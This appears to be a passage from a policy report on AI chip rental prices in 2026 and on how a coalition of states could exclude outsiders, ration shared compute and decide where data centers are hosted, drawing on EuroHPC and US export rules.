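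The indexes agree much more on the direction of prices than on their level. In mid-March, another company, Silicon Data, put the B200 at just over $5, more than twice Ornn's price from earlier that month. Ornn tracks actual deals, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm, combines prices from large clouds, small clouds and marketplaces with its own surveys, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Comparing a spring price from one index with an autumn price from another could therefore show a false trend.

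According to 中财网, a provider recovers the cost of a B200 in about nine months at early December prices. Chips last for years, so the "tolls" add up to several times the cost of the pool, as they did with twenty members in the example. In Buchanan's terms, users were crowded and somebody should have been adding capacity. Companies were trying to, but couldn't get the chips.

Some of the prices then fell. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in the preceding weeks. The figures below come from a summary of that article in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) and from a newsletter by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The B300 is a slightly newer chip in the same family as the B200.

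| Rental | Fall in price | Period |
|---|---|---|
| B300, Ornn index | 24% | Mid-October to late November |
| H200, Ornn index | 16% | Early to late November |
| B200, Ornn index | 8.8% | 8 to 24 November |
| Small Blackwell clusters from SpaceX | 20–35% | Late November |
| Some multi-year contracts | 30–40% | A few weeks before 1 December |

Prices did not fall evenly. In the week to 28 November, according to EconoTimes, the price of the B300 fell another 5.7%, while the B200 rose 4.7% and the H100 and H200 also gained. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out chips, confirmed that it had cut prices for small clusters but said that large training clusters were still getting more expensive. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim would be consistent with training runs needing large blocks of chips, which are harder to find than the same number of chips in scattered lots.

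Prices for long contracts fell much further than hourly rental prices. An hourly price mainly reflects how scarce chips are today, while a three-year price also reflects how scarce customers expect them to be in 2028. The simplest reading is that chips were still short in early December 2026, but customers had begun to doubt the shortage would last.

### Whether shutting outsiders out frees chips for members

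The BIS rule took effect in the middle of this slide, but the timing doesn't prove that exclusion relieved the crowding. SemiAnalysis did expect the rule to increase the supply of chips in the United States, as companies redirected them from Southeast Asia.

A little algebra gives a sense of how large the effect could be. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and a coalition removes a share s of demand. The price has to fall until the remaining customers want all the chips. How far it falls depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price drops by 1%. For a small s:

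fall in price ≈ s/ε

The more strongly customers respond to price (the higher ε is), the smaller the discount needed to fill the empty places.

Garcia Herrero's article put rentals abroad at 23% of China's computing power. 快科技's *GPU现货积压，租金跌超30%！中国公司合法远程租用位于他国英伟达芯片被堵死* (2026) gives a similar industry estimate of at most about a quarter. But s is a share of the world's demand. If China uses 15% of the world's AI computing power, its foreign rentals are about 3.5% of the world total (23% of 15%). With an elasticity of 0.5, removing all of them would lower the price by about 7%. A member that rents 2,000 B200s at $9.52 an hour would save about $12 million of its $167 million annual bill.

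That is worth having, but it can't explain a fall of 30–40% in multi-year rents. For the loss of 3.5% of demand to lower the price by 35%, the elasticity would have to be about 0.08, so customers would cut their use by only about 5% if the price doubled. Companies that plan years ahead are unlikely to respond so little. Both the 15% and the 0.5 are assumptions, but only rather extreme values would make exclusion the main cause.

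A better objection to the calculation is that most chips are under contract, so the freed chips make up a larger share of those available to rent. If only a fifth of all chips came up for rent in a given period, adding 3.5% of the total would increase the number available by about 17%. Prices could then drop sharply for a while. But existing data centers have until 17 February 2027 to get licenses for their Chinese customers, so the rule can't have forced many of those customers out by the end of November. It could immediately divert new shipments and change expectations.

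Nvidia had also started to push Chinese customers out before BIS did. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 7 November that the company wanted foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) described the same quota two days later. Some of the early November fall in prices may therefore be a response to Nvidia's actions rather than to those of BIS, but the B300 had been getting cheaper since mid-October.

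The best evidence that exclusion can help members comes from chip manufacturing. In March 2026, when uncertainty about the rules held up sales of H200s to China, Nvidia moved its production capacity at TSMC to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had ordered. CNAS cites this as a direct tradeoff, which seems right, since capacity that would have made chips for China went to making chips for American companies.

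In the same example, the relief can disappear if a Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia legally buys H200s for a data center at home. The company leaves the rental market, but its purchase adds to demand for TSMC's manufacturing capacity. Freed chips may also go to buyers the coalition wants to exclude. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sales of B300s surged after the rule, and that one vendor in Shenzhen also sells to Russians and Iranians.

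When less crowding lowers the market price, every customer who can still rent benefits, including companies from states that have not joined the coalition. To limit that benefit to members, the coalition would have to exclude all non-members or reserve the freed chips for members in its own pool.

### Other reasons prices fell in November

AI developers were giving up chips for reasons unrelated to China. Parekh recounts that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX. SpaceX then offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, below the market price of $6.53. By the TPP measure, those chips have about one and a half times the computing power of the 15,000 B200s in Tencent's contract in Japan, so Anthropic's decision released more capacity than excluding Tencent, one of China's largest known renters, would.

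Smaller developers were doing the same thing more quietly. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who described start-ups that had committed to more servers than they could use. If many companies reserve chips they don't need because they fear a shortage, as manufacturers' customers did after the pandemic, they create part of the shortage themselves, and it can end quickly once they stop.

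SpaceX's price cut only brought small customers down to roughly what Anthropic and Google already paid, from about $15 an hour for Blackwell chips to $10–12. Most of SpaceX's leases are short, so it has reason to rent out idle chips before the new generation arrives. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. A customer who expects that many new chips has little reason to sign a three-year lease at autumn prices.

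财联社 lists higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers among the reasons demand for Nvidia's chips cooled. But tight credit can either lower or raise rents. It makes some start-ups cancel their plans, and it makes others rent old chips because they can't borrow to buy new ones. Some analysts gave this shift to renting as a reason for the rise in H100 rents.

Meanwhile, chip rents rose during the year while the price of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge, fell (Phillips 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). Parekh's figures show B200 rents up 48% since late August and Anthropic's token prices down 49%. A company that rents chips to sell tokens can't keep doing this for long unless it gets many more tokens out of each chip, and if it rents fewer chips, rents fall.

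Rents had dropped like this before, when no new rule could explain it. BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper* reports that the H200's rent fell from $7 an hour to about $4 in three weeks in May 2026. By November it was back above $6. No one can tell from the November prices how much exclusion relieved crowding, because so many causes were at work in the same few weeks. The data will be more useful after February 2027, the deadline for providers without licenses to cut their Chinese customers back below the threshold.

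### Outsiders who pay for the pool

Outsiders use capacity, but their payments can also fund more of it. In the 2026 shortage, according to SemiAnalysis, a provider could sometimes demand the full value of a contract in advance, which was enough to buy the whole cluster. The provider could then build a data center without spending its own money. If the customer was Chinese, excluding it might mean that nobody built the data center and members gained no chips. Such payments could be large, as with Alibaba's $2.12 billion deposit in the Megaspeed records.

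The formula can take account of this. If η is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%, the fall in price from excluding a share s becomes

s/(ε + η)

With the earlier values and no response from supply, the price falls by 7%. If η is 1, it falls by about 2.3%. If providers can add capacity at constant cost, η is so large that the price hardly changes, as when extra swimming pools can be built at 100 each. Excluding outsiders then still denies them chips but gives members no additional room.

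For 2026 and much of 2027, η for new chips is probably low, because money can't get a chip factory finished in a few months. An outsider's deposit in that period mostly determines who gets a chip, and if the outsider is gone, another customer will take that chip. The argument that outsiders pay for growth is much stronger for buildings and power supplies, which a developer can finance and finish sooner. It will also get stronger if chips stop being the limit, and 中财网 reports fears that chips could soon be produced faster than data centers are ready to take them. Other backers could replace some of the money lost from outsiders. Nvidia alone has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers.

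Outsiders could also pay for hours that no member wants. In the example with six members in one time zone, 7,000 of the 10,000 chips are idle at night. Renting them out for ten hours a night at $2.74 would bring in about $70 million a year and crowd nobody, as long as the outsiders left by morning. A coalition that refuses this business gives up the $70 million without reducing congestion. Its only gain is a more exclusive membership, so it should be fairly sure that someone will join because of it.

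## Rationing: how members could divide a limited supply

When all of a coalition's chips are busy, one member can get more only if another waits. Suppose three states share 10,000 H100s, divided into 100 units of 100 chips each. State A contributed 60 units, B 30 and C 10, and each normally uses what it contributed. Then C urgently needs 40 units instead of its usual 10 for one month, say to find and repair security flaws in its hospitals' software before attackers do. The members now want 130 units, 30 more than they have.

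| Method | Who gets the chips | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Whoever pays most | Wealth, and work that soon earns money |
| Fixed quota | Each member, up to a ceiling set in advance | The status or bargaining power behind the ceiling |
| Priority class | Users in a higher class before users in a lower one | Belonging to the right class |
| Merit review | Applicants whose proposals the reviewers rate highest | Good projects, and skill at writing proposals |
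| Contribution shares | Each member, in proportion to what it put in | Investment |

Real arrangements usually mix these methods. EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, has some of all five.

### Price, and free access for those who can't pay

Suppose the coalition auctions all 100 units every month and returns the proceeds to members in proportion to their contributions. Like Buchanan's toll, the auction price charges members for the capacity they use. If C wins 40 units, it pays for 40 but gets back a tenth of the revenue, so its net payment covers the 30 units beyond its share. At October 2026 prices, that is about $5.9 million for a 30-day month. If A gives up 20 units and B ten, A receives about $3.9 million and B about $2 million.

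An auction is quick and doesn't need a committee to judge whose work matters most. But a bid partly reflects the bidder's wealth. If A is home to a large AI company, that company could outbid C's hospitals every month. Members who pay the full market price also gain little from the coalition compared with ordinary customers.

EuroHPC rations only a small part of its computing time by price. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), companies can buy time for commercial work at market rates, but only up to 20% of the EU's share of each machine. Most other users of that share pay nothing.

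The United States also gives some compute away through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot in January 2024. American researchers and teachers propose projects, reviewers select some of them, and federal agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft give those projects free computing time. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on the resource over six years, or about $430 million a year. Congress provided $30 million for fiscal year 2026, about 7% of that annual amount. At the October price, $30 million would rent about 1,250 H100s for a year, with less than a quarter of the computing power that INF Tech rented in Jakarta.

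A fixed budget also buys less compute when rents rise. B200 rents nearly quadrupled on Ornn's index between March and December 2026, so the same grant bought about a quarter as many chip-hours. A coalition that wants to protect its poorer members should probably promise them chip-hours rather than money.

### Contribution shares at EuroHPC

EuroHPC divides time on its machines mainly according to who paid for them. In *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, Wood (2025) counted eight machines in operation with 30,324 GPUs in total, less than half the number of chips that Speedmatrix ordered from Aivres.

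For a high-end machine, the EU's central budget pays up to half the total cost, and the EU gets the same share of the running time. For a mid-range machine, the limit is 35%. The host state gets the remaining time, or a group of host states divides it. For example, IT4Innovations' *Karolina Supercomputer Users Celebrate Success at EuroHPC User Days 2025* reports that 35% of the Czech machine Karolina is reserved for projects that apply through EuroHPC. The Czechs allocate the other 65%. A Portuguese researcher who wants to use Karolina therefore has to compete for the 35%, but can also apply for the EU's share of the other machines.

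A state that hosts none of the computers thus has no guaranteed hours, but its researchers can still win some from the common share. This share makes EuroHPC more than a set of national computers. If every hour went to whoever paid for it, a small state would get about as much as it could have bought alone, though it could also swap hours and use more chips at once.

EU member states can join EuroHPC, and so can countries associated with Horizon Europe or Digital Europe, two EU funding programs. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), a candidate must accept the partnership's statutes in writing, give its reasons for applying, and show that its national computing strategy fits EuroHPC's aims. The Governing Board then weighs what the candidate would add. According to EuroHPC JU's *News*, Switzerland joined in 2019, left, and rejoined as the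 38th participating state after associating with both programs.

The EU's share is closed to users based anywhere else, such as the United States or China, unless the Governing Board makes an exception in the EU's interest. Eligibility also depends on which program funded the machine. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* explains that British users remained eligible after Brexit for machines funded under Horizon 2020, the program that preceded Horizon Europe. A coalition could likewise let states that leave keep using the machines they helped buy. This would make contributing less risky for states, but it would also give them less reason to stay.

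In January 2026 the EU extended the principle to "AI gigafactories", sites meant to have at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the largest existing EuroHPC sites for AI. The EU pays up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, one or more participating states pay at least as much, and a mostly private consortium pays the rest. Each funder's share of computing time equals its share of that cost. If the EU and one state each pay 17%, each gets 17% of the time, and the consortium can use or sell the remaining two thirds or so.

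Participating states' votes in a site's public oversight body are also based on their contributions. The body must approve any access agreement with a foreign entity that might raise concerns about the EU's security or strategic interests. This approval matters because the consortium has most of the compute hours and a commercial reason to sell them to whoever pays.

### Peer review of the common share

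Most users of the EU's share pay nothing, so reviewers, rather than price, have to limit demand. In one part of this system, AI projects in science can get up to 25% of EuroHPC's share, and all applications go through peer review (ADR Association, 2025). The timetable is from Wood. The last column adds the longest wait after just missing a deadline, assuming the deadlines are evenly spaced.

| Type of access | Deadlines | Time from deadline to decision or access | Longest wait |
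|---|---|---|---|
| Small tests and software development | Monthly | 2 weeks | About 6 weeks |
| AI and data-intensive science | Every two months | 1 month | 3 months |
| Large projects ("regular") | Twice a year | 4 months | 10 months |
| The largest projects ("extreme scale") | Twice a year | 6 months | 12 months |

The applicants that need the most computing power wait longest. This arrangement is sensible for a climate simulation that will run for a year, but it would be useless to C, whose emergency lasts a month.

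EuroHPC JU's *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025) reports that EuroHPC had awarded more than 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects by December 2025. (A node hour is one server running for an hour.) The average award is about 62,000 node hours, or seven servers running for a year. The figures leave out rejected applications, so they don't give a success rate. But EuroHPC JU warns applicants for AI access that high demand may make parts of some machines unavailable, which suggests that users want more than EuroHPC has.

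Even the special awards are small by the standards of commercial AI. In a competition to promote large AI models, four start-ups won a combined 8 million GPU hours. That is enough for fewer than three training runs like DeepSeek's final one for V3, and the start-ups' chips were older.

Peer review suits science because scientists are used to describing their work to strangers and publishing the results. EuroHPC requires most users of the EU's portion to share what they learn, but exempts small companies' private projects. A defense ministry or a company with a secret training method would be much less willing to apply on those terms. Reviewers also have no obvious way to compare a good physics proposal from A with a public emergency in C.

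EuroHPC handles some of these cases outside the competition. At the EU's request, EuroHPC's executive director must give direct access for emergencies, or for work the EU considers essential to its security and defense. The Governing Board can also make special rules for strategic projects. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists an October 2026 decision on computing time in 2027 and 2028 for Destination Earth, the EU's project to build a detailed digital model of the planet. In practice, EuroHPC has a priority class above its peer review, and the hours given to that class aren't available to ordinary applicants.

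### Tiers and ceilings in the AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious attempt to ration AI chips among countries was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Limit on advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national ceiling |
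| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–27, or about 50,000 H100s |
| 3 | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial |

Tier 2 countries had several ways to exceed the ceiling. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year didn't count toward it. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its ceiling to about 100,000 H100s. A company from a tier 2 country could also apply for a separate allowance if it met American security standards. That allowance would have reached about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

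The rule also limited where companies could put their chips. A cloud provider headquartered in tier 1 could get a general approval to build data centers abroad without a license for each shipment. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one tier 2 country. An American provider also had to keep at least half in the United States. A provider with 200,000 H100s could place at most 50,000 across all tier 2 countries, and at most 14,000 in any one of them, such as India.

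The doubled ceiling is probably the most useful idea for a coalition. Under it, a government could get a specific amount of compute in return for a specific commitment, which is close to how a membership good is supposed to work. But many governments paid more attention to being in tier 2 than to this offer.

The European Union had the clearest complaint, because ten of its members were in tier 1 and seventeen in tier 2, although all 27 belong to a single market in which goods are supposed to move freely. Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day BIS announced the rule, arguing that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits and was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland objected to being placed below other NATO allies. The tiers would also have divided EuroHPC, because six of the first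 13 AI Factories that Wood lists are in tier 2 countries (Austria, Bulgaria, Greece, Luxembourg, Poland and Slovenia).

A ceiling of 50,000 H100s would hardly have constrained most of these countries at first, because all eight EuroHPC machines together had about 30,000 GPUs, but it would have mattered as they expanded. JUPITER, the largest EuroHPC machine, has about 24,000 AI chips, so a single gigafactory with three times as many would exceed the ceiling. Poland, unlike Germany, would have had to ask Washington for special treatment to build one.

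Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, partly because downgrading dozens of countries to second-tier status would have damaged relations with them. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The ceilings caused diplomatic friction before any country had reached its limit, but nobody ever applied them, so there is no evidence of how well they would have rationed chips.

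A coalition could avoid some of this by publishing a test for each tier, so that a government knows what it must do to move up. It would still have trouble if the tests put two close allies in different tiers.

### American buyers first

In 2025 some members of Congress wanted a simpler rule that put American customers first. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer their advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October. Nvidia lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of the final law that December.

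BIS adopted part of the idea a month later, when it opened the way for H200 sales to China. An exporter seeking a license had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. BIS also capped shipments of each type of chip to China at half the total computing power that American customers had received from that type. If Americans had received 600,000 H200s, Chinese customers could get up to 300,000. The rule combines priority for American customers with a Chinese quota that grows with American purchases.

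Supporters can cite Nvidia's shift of TSMC capacity from H200s to newer chips as evidence that Chinese and American orders compete. But the bill and the BIS rule protected only customers in the United States. A company in an allied country, such as Japan, would have had no claim under either if sales to China delayed its order.

A coalition could give all members priority over all outsiders. This would make membership more valuable when chips are scarce. The benefit would be less convincing if the supplier state's own companies still came first among members, because the other members would get only what those companies left, which would be least during a shortage.

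### Who would leave the three-member pool

A and B want their usual 60 and 30 units in every row of the table below except the one where A's needs grow. When A and B make room for C, they do so in proportion to their contributions.

| Method | A | B | C | Who has most reason to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, if C bids highest | 40 | 20 | 40 | C, if it can't afford the next emergency |
| Quota: no ceiling for A, 20 each for B and C | 60 | 20 | 20 | B, which gets less than it put in |
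| Priority for emergencies | 40 | 20 | 40 | A, if emergencies become common |
| Priority for A's own users, whose needs grow to 80 | 80 | 15 | 5 | B and C |
| Merit review that takes four months | 60 | 30 | 10 | C |
| Contribution shares | 60 | 30 | 10 | C |

For the merit row, we assume that earlier awards stay in place until the reviewers decide. C may win its 40 units, but it would get them three months after it needed them.

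Contribution shares are the safest rule for A and B, since neither ever gets less than it put in. But they are the least useful rule for C, which would be no worse off keeping its 1,000 chips at home. A small state joins a pool largely because it can occasionally get more compute than it owns, which contribution shares never allow.

Emergency priority gives C what it needs, and A loses little if emergencies are rare. With one emergency month a year, A loses an average of 1.7 units, less than 3% of its contribution. With one every other month, A loses an average of ten units, while C uses 25 despite contributing only ten. The coalition therefore needs someone other than C to decide what counts as an emergency, as EuroHPC does by requiring a request from the EU.

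A loan would work better than any of the methods in the table. C takes 40 units this month, borrowing 20 from A and ten from B, and then uses 7.5 units instead of ten in each of the next twelve months. That returns all 30 borrowed units, so every member gets its contributed share over the full period. C doesn't need $5.9 million in cash, and it has little reason to exaggerate an emergency because it has to return what it borrows. The loan assumes that C's need is temporary and that A and B have work they can postpone.

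The main risk is that C takes the 40 units and then leaves. Even if C gave up all ten of its own units each month, repaying the loan would take three months. A and B should therefore require a member in debt to leave its chips in the pool until it has repaid. This will be harder to enforce if the chips are in a data center on C's territory.

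## Hosting: whether data centers in member states strengthen a coalition

In the three-member pool, A and B can easily collect what C owes if C's chips are in A's data center, because they can block C's users from the chips. If the chips are in C's capital, A and B can only ask C for what it owes. Location therefore matters even when everyone uses the chips over a network, so a coalition has to decide which members will host them.

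### Four kinds of control over one data center

A host state always controls the land under a data center but may control nothing else. At the Malaysian site where Megaspeed's subsidiary reportedly ran chips for Alibaba, four parties each had a different kind of control.

| Kind of control | Who had it in Johor | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Malaysia | Taxing, inspecting, cutting the power, sending in the police |
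| The building | YTL, the conglomerate that built it | Ending the lease, locking the doors |
| The chips | Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary | Choosing customers, switching them off, selling the chips |
| The supplier state's law | The United States | Refusing new chips, parts and software; blacklisting companies |

Malaysia, YTL or Speedmatrix could stop the computing within a day. The United States would take longer, because chips that are already installed keep running. Stopping a data center is much easier than taking it over. Police can close a building, but a new owner would need engineers, software and a supply of replacement parts to run the chips.

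Governments often call what they want from hosting "compute sovereignty". In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) divide the idea into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of those that supply the chips. They counted the sites of nine large US, Chinese and European cloud providers, which together have about 70% of the world market.

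According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the nine providers had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centers. AI chips were available in 132 of them, in 33 countries. The United States had 26 of the 132, China 22, the European Union 27 and the rest of the world 57. Nine of the 33 countries had only chips suited to inference. Brazil was the only one of the 33 in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

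Thirty-three countries have some compute within their borders. If the provider must also be domestic, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. Very few would qualify if the chips also had to come from a domestic company, since most come from Nvidia.

The count gives a small cluster in South Africa the same weight as a huge one in Virginia. It also leaves out smaller companies such as Indosat and Speedmatrix, which owned the chips in the best-documented Chinese rentals. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead measures data center projects by their monetary value. It covers 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, announced up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects described as having AI uses,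 the American share of value was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of the total value. Projects with unidentified operators made up another 36%, so the American and Chinese shares may both be too low.

International law lets a state claim authority over its own companies abroad as well as over its territory, so Washington has a legal claim on roughly half of this investment, whichever country it is in. Richardson and colleagues stress that a claim is not the same as control. If the host orders an American operator to keep a customer that Washington has ordered it to drop, the operator has to disobey one of the two governments.

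### What a host can add

A member with spare electricity and building sites lets the coalition run more chips when electricity or land is the limit. In 2026 the tightest limit was the supply of chips, so a new data center in a member state would mostly have moved chips from somewhere else. But data centers take time to plan and build, so a coalition choosing sites now should care more about 2028, when new chip factories may have made electricity the limit again. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu also point to the energy, water and land that data centers use, and a government whose voters resent this may regret its promise to host one.

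Hosting brings investment, tax revenue and perhaps a share of the compute, all of which a government would risk losing by leaving the coalition. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But a host also has a stake in keeping customers from outside the coalition. By one estimate, nearly half of Malaysia's data center capacity has Chinese links. If so, excluding China would cost Malaysia money. Hosting binds a state to the coalition only if members pay most of the rent, or if the host can't keep its data centers up to date without the coalition's chips.

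A data center in a member state is within reach of that state's courts and police. American officials can't search a warehouse in Johor without Malaysia's permission, but a cooperative host can count the chips, compare them with customs records and arrest smugglers. A cloud provider's screening can't replace that work. The host has to be willing to do it, though, and do it early enough to help. In the Megaspeed case, Malaysia's investigation began about two years after the American one, and police who start that late add little. An unfriendly government can also use its police to seize the chips.

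### Compute havens and targets

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield warns of a "compute haven", analogous to a tax haven, that attracts AI developers by not applying the safeguards other states require. A host that checks customers carelessly would be a narrower case, since it too would win business by being laxer than the other members.

A host is tempted to ignore a hidden outsider's rental because it collects all the tax revenue but bears only part of the harm. Suppose the outsider rents 2,000 H100s for $48 million a year, and the host collects 10% of that, $4.8 million, in taxes. If the rental harms the coalition by $20 million a year, spread equally over ten members, the host bears only $2 million of the harm. It therefore gains $2.8 million by ignoring the rental, while the coalition as a whole loses a net $15.2 million. If the coalition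 catches one such case in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $28 million to deter the host.

Belfield expects other states to deal with havens by refusing to sell them chips. This works well against a state that openly advertises weak rules, but less well against one that passes good rules and employs too few inspectors to enforce them, because other states may not notice for years and the chips already there keep working. A better safeguard is to make somebody else responsible too, so that the host's laxness matters less. American courts can easily penalize an American company that runs a data center in a lax state, so the company has its own reasons to check customers.

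A data center can also become a target, whether it is at home or abroad. A coalition that keeps every chip in one country gives attackers a single place to aim at. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) describes how, in December 2021, an accidental outage at one Amazon data center in Virginia stopped banking apps, warehouses and robot vacuum cleaners across the eastern United States. If a coalition spreads its chips equally across ten sites, an attack that disables one removes a tenth of the capacity. Spreading chips out doesn't protect large training runs, which need thousands of chips close together.

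### When would a host keep the chips?

Investors who build something expensive in another country are in a weak position afterwards because they can't easily remove it. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A country that hosts AI chips has to compare what it could gain by seizing them with what it would gain in later years by keeping its word.

Suppose the chips on its territory do work worth V = 100 a year. If the host seizes them, their value falls by a fraction d each year, because newer chips outclass them, parts break and the manufacturer no longer supports them. If it leaves them alone, it receives a benefit of b every year from taxes, rents and its own share of the compute, as the owners keep replacing old chips with new ones. The host also values next year's income at a fraction β of this year's. It does better by keeping its word if

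b/(1 − β) > V/(1 − β(1 − d))

The left side is the value of all future benefits from cooperation, and the right side is the value of the seized chips. With d = 40% and β = 0.9, the seized chips are worth about 217. Cooperation is worth 10b, so b has to be at least 22. A host that gets a bit more than a fifth of the value of the chips' work each year therefore has no reason to seize them.

| Situation | Value of the seized chips | Yearly benefit needed to keep the host honest |
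|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 217 | 22 |
| Without support, chips lose 80% of their value each year | 122 | 12 |
| The supplier can switch off nine tenths of the seized chips | 22 | 2 |
| Each year there is a 20% chance that the supplier ends deliveries anyway | 217 | 61 |
| In three years the host can get equally good chips elsewhere | 217 | 80 |

Chips age fast, which makes them hard to stockpile and protects their owners fairly well, but this protection depends on the host believing that more chips will come. In the fourth row, only the host's trust in the supplier falls, and the benefit it needs nearly triples. A supplier state that keeps rewriting its export rules therefore makes its own chips less safe abroad.

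Switching off stolen chips looks like the best remedy in the table. Belfield describes a design in which each chip needs a regularly renewed digital certificate and slows down or stops without it. But the supplier could also use this switch to disable chips that a host had bought legitimately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that countries that import chips will resist this concentration of power. A switch that needed the consent of several members, including one the host trusts, might be easier to accept.

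A host is probably less likely to seize a data center outright than to raise its taxes or electricity prices a little each year, with no single increase large enough to be worth a dispute. If moving 10,000 H100s to another country puts them out of use for six months, the owner loses about $120 million in rent at October 2026 prices, plus the cost of the move. The host can extract nearly that much before the owner would do better to leave. Long contracts with fixed tax and power terms help, provided a court outside the host's control can enforce them.

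### Southeast Asia: hosts under suspicion

Under the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Section 744.24 depends on the customer, but this additional requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even to a data center with no Chinese customers. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

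Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States don't need this license if they meet reporting requirements. If an American cloud company that meets them and a Malaysian one each open a data center in Johor, only the Malaysian company needs the license for its chips. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) notes that this could give American cloud firms an advantage in Thailand.

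The exemption shifts control of the chips toward American companies without moving the data centers. This could change the region considerably, because when Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed the six largest American and Chinese cloud providers in October 2023, every major site they found in Malaysia and Thailand belonged to a Chinese provider. More American ownership would make exclusion easier for a coalition led by Washington to enforce, but Malaysia would be hosting an industry that it neither owns nor supplies.

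BIS combines this with threats. States that tolerate evasion can face penalties such as import restrictions and a lower export-control status. BIS may also put foreign companies and people involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving American exports. Import restrictions probably matter most to a government, because they could hurt exporters that have nothing to do with AI. In its summary of the rule, BIS explains how a country can join the list of five but mentions no test for removing one.

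The first official responses were cautious. The Malaysian government said on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, that data centers must comply, while analysts warned CNA that the industry could grow more slowly. Singapore was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). We cannot tell from either response how hard the two governments will look for violations.

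Lenders reacted more visibly. Data center companies in the Asia-Pacific region have borrowed more than $49 billion since 2023, according to El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026). Banks that arrange a large loan usually sell parts of it to other lenders (syndication), and several of these sales have run into trouble. Details of the first three loans below come from The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026), and details of the last come from Faisal's *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (2026).

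| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, owned by Bain Capital | $6.6 billion | ByteDance, in Malaysia | Syndication delayed while banks seek stricter terms |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba, in Malaysia | At least one bank declined to underwrite the whole loan |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent, in Thailand | A private credit fund stepped back |
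| Zankore, an Indonesian start-up | $3.1 billion | None named | Five banks could not sell the loan on |

Lenders have begun to inspect borrowers' customer lists and to require an American export license before they release loans for chips. They worry that a borrower without a license will get no chips, or lose its main tenant, and then default. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) attributes loan delays to doubts about whether borrowers will get licenses.

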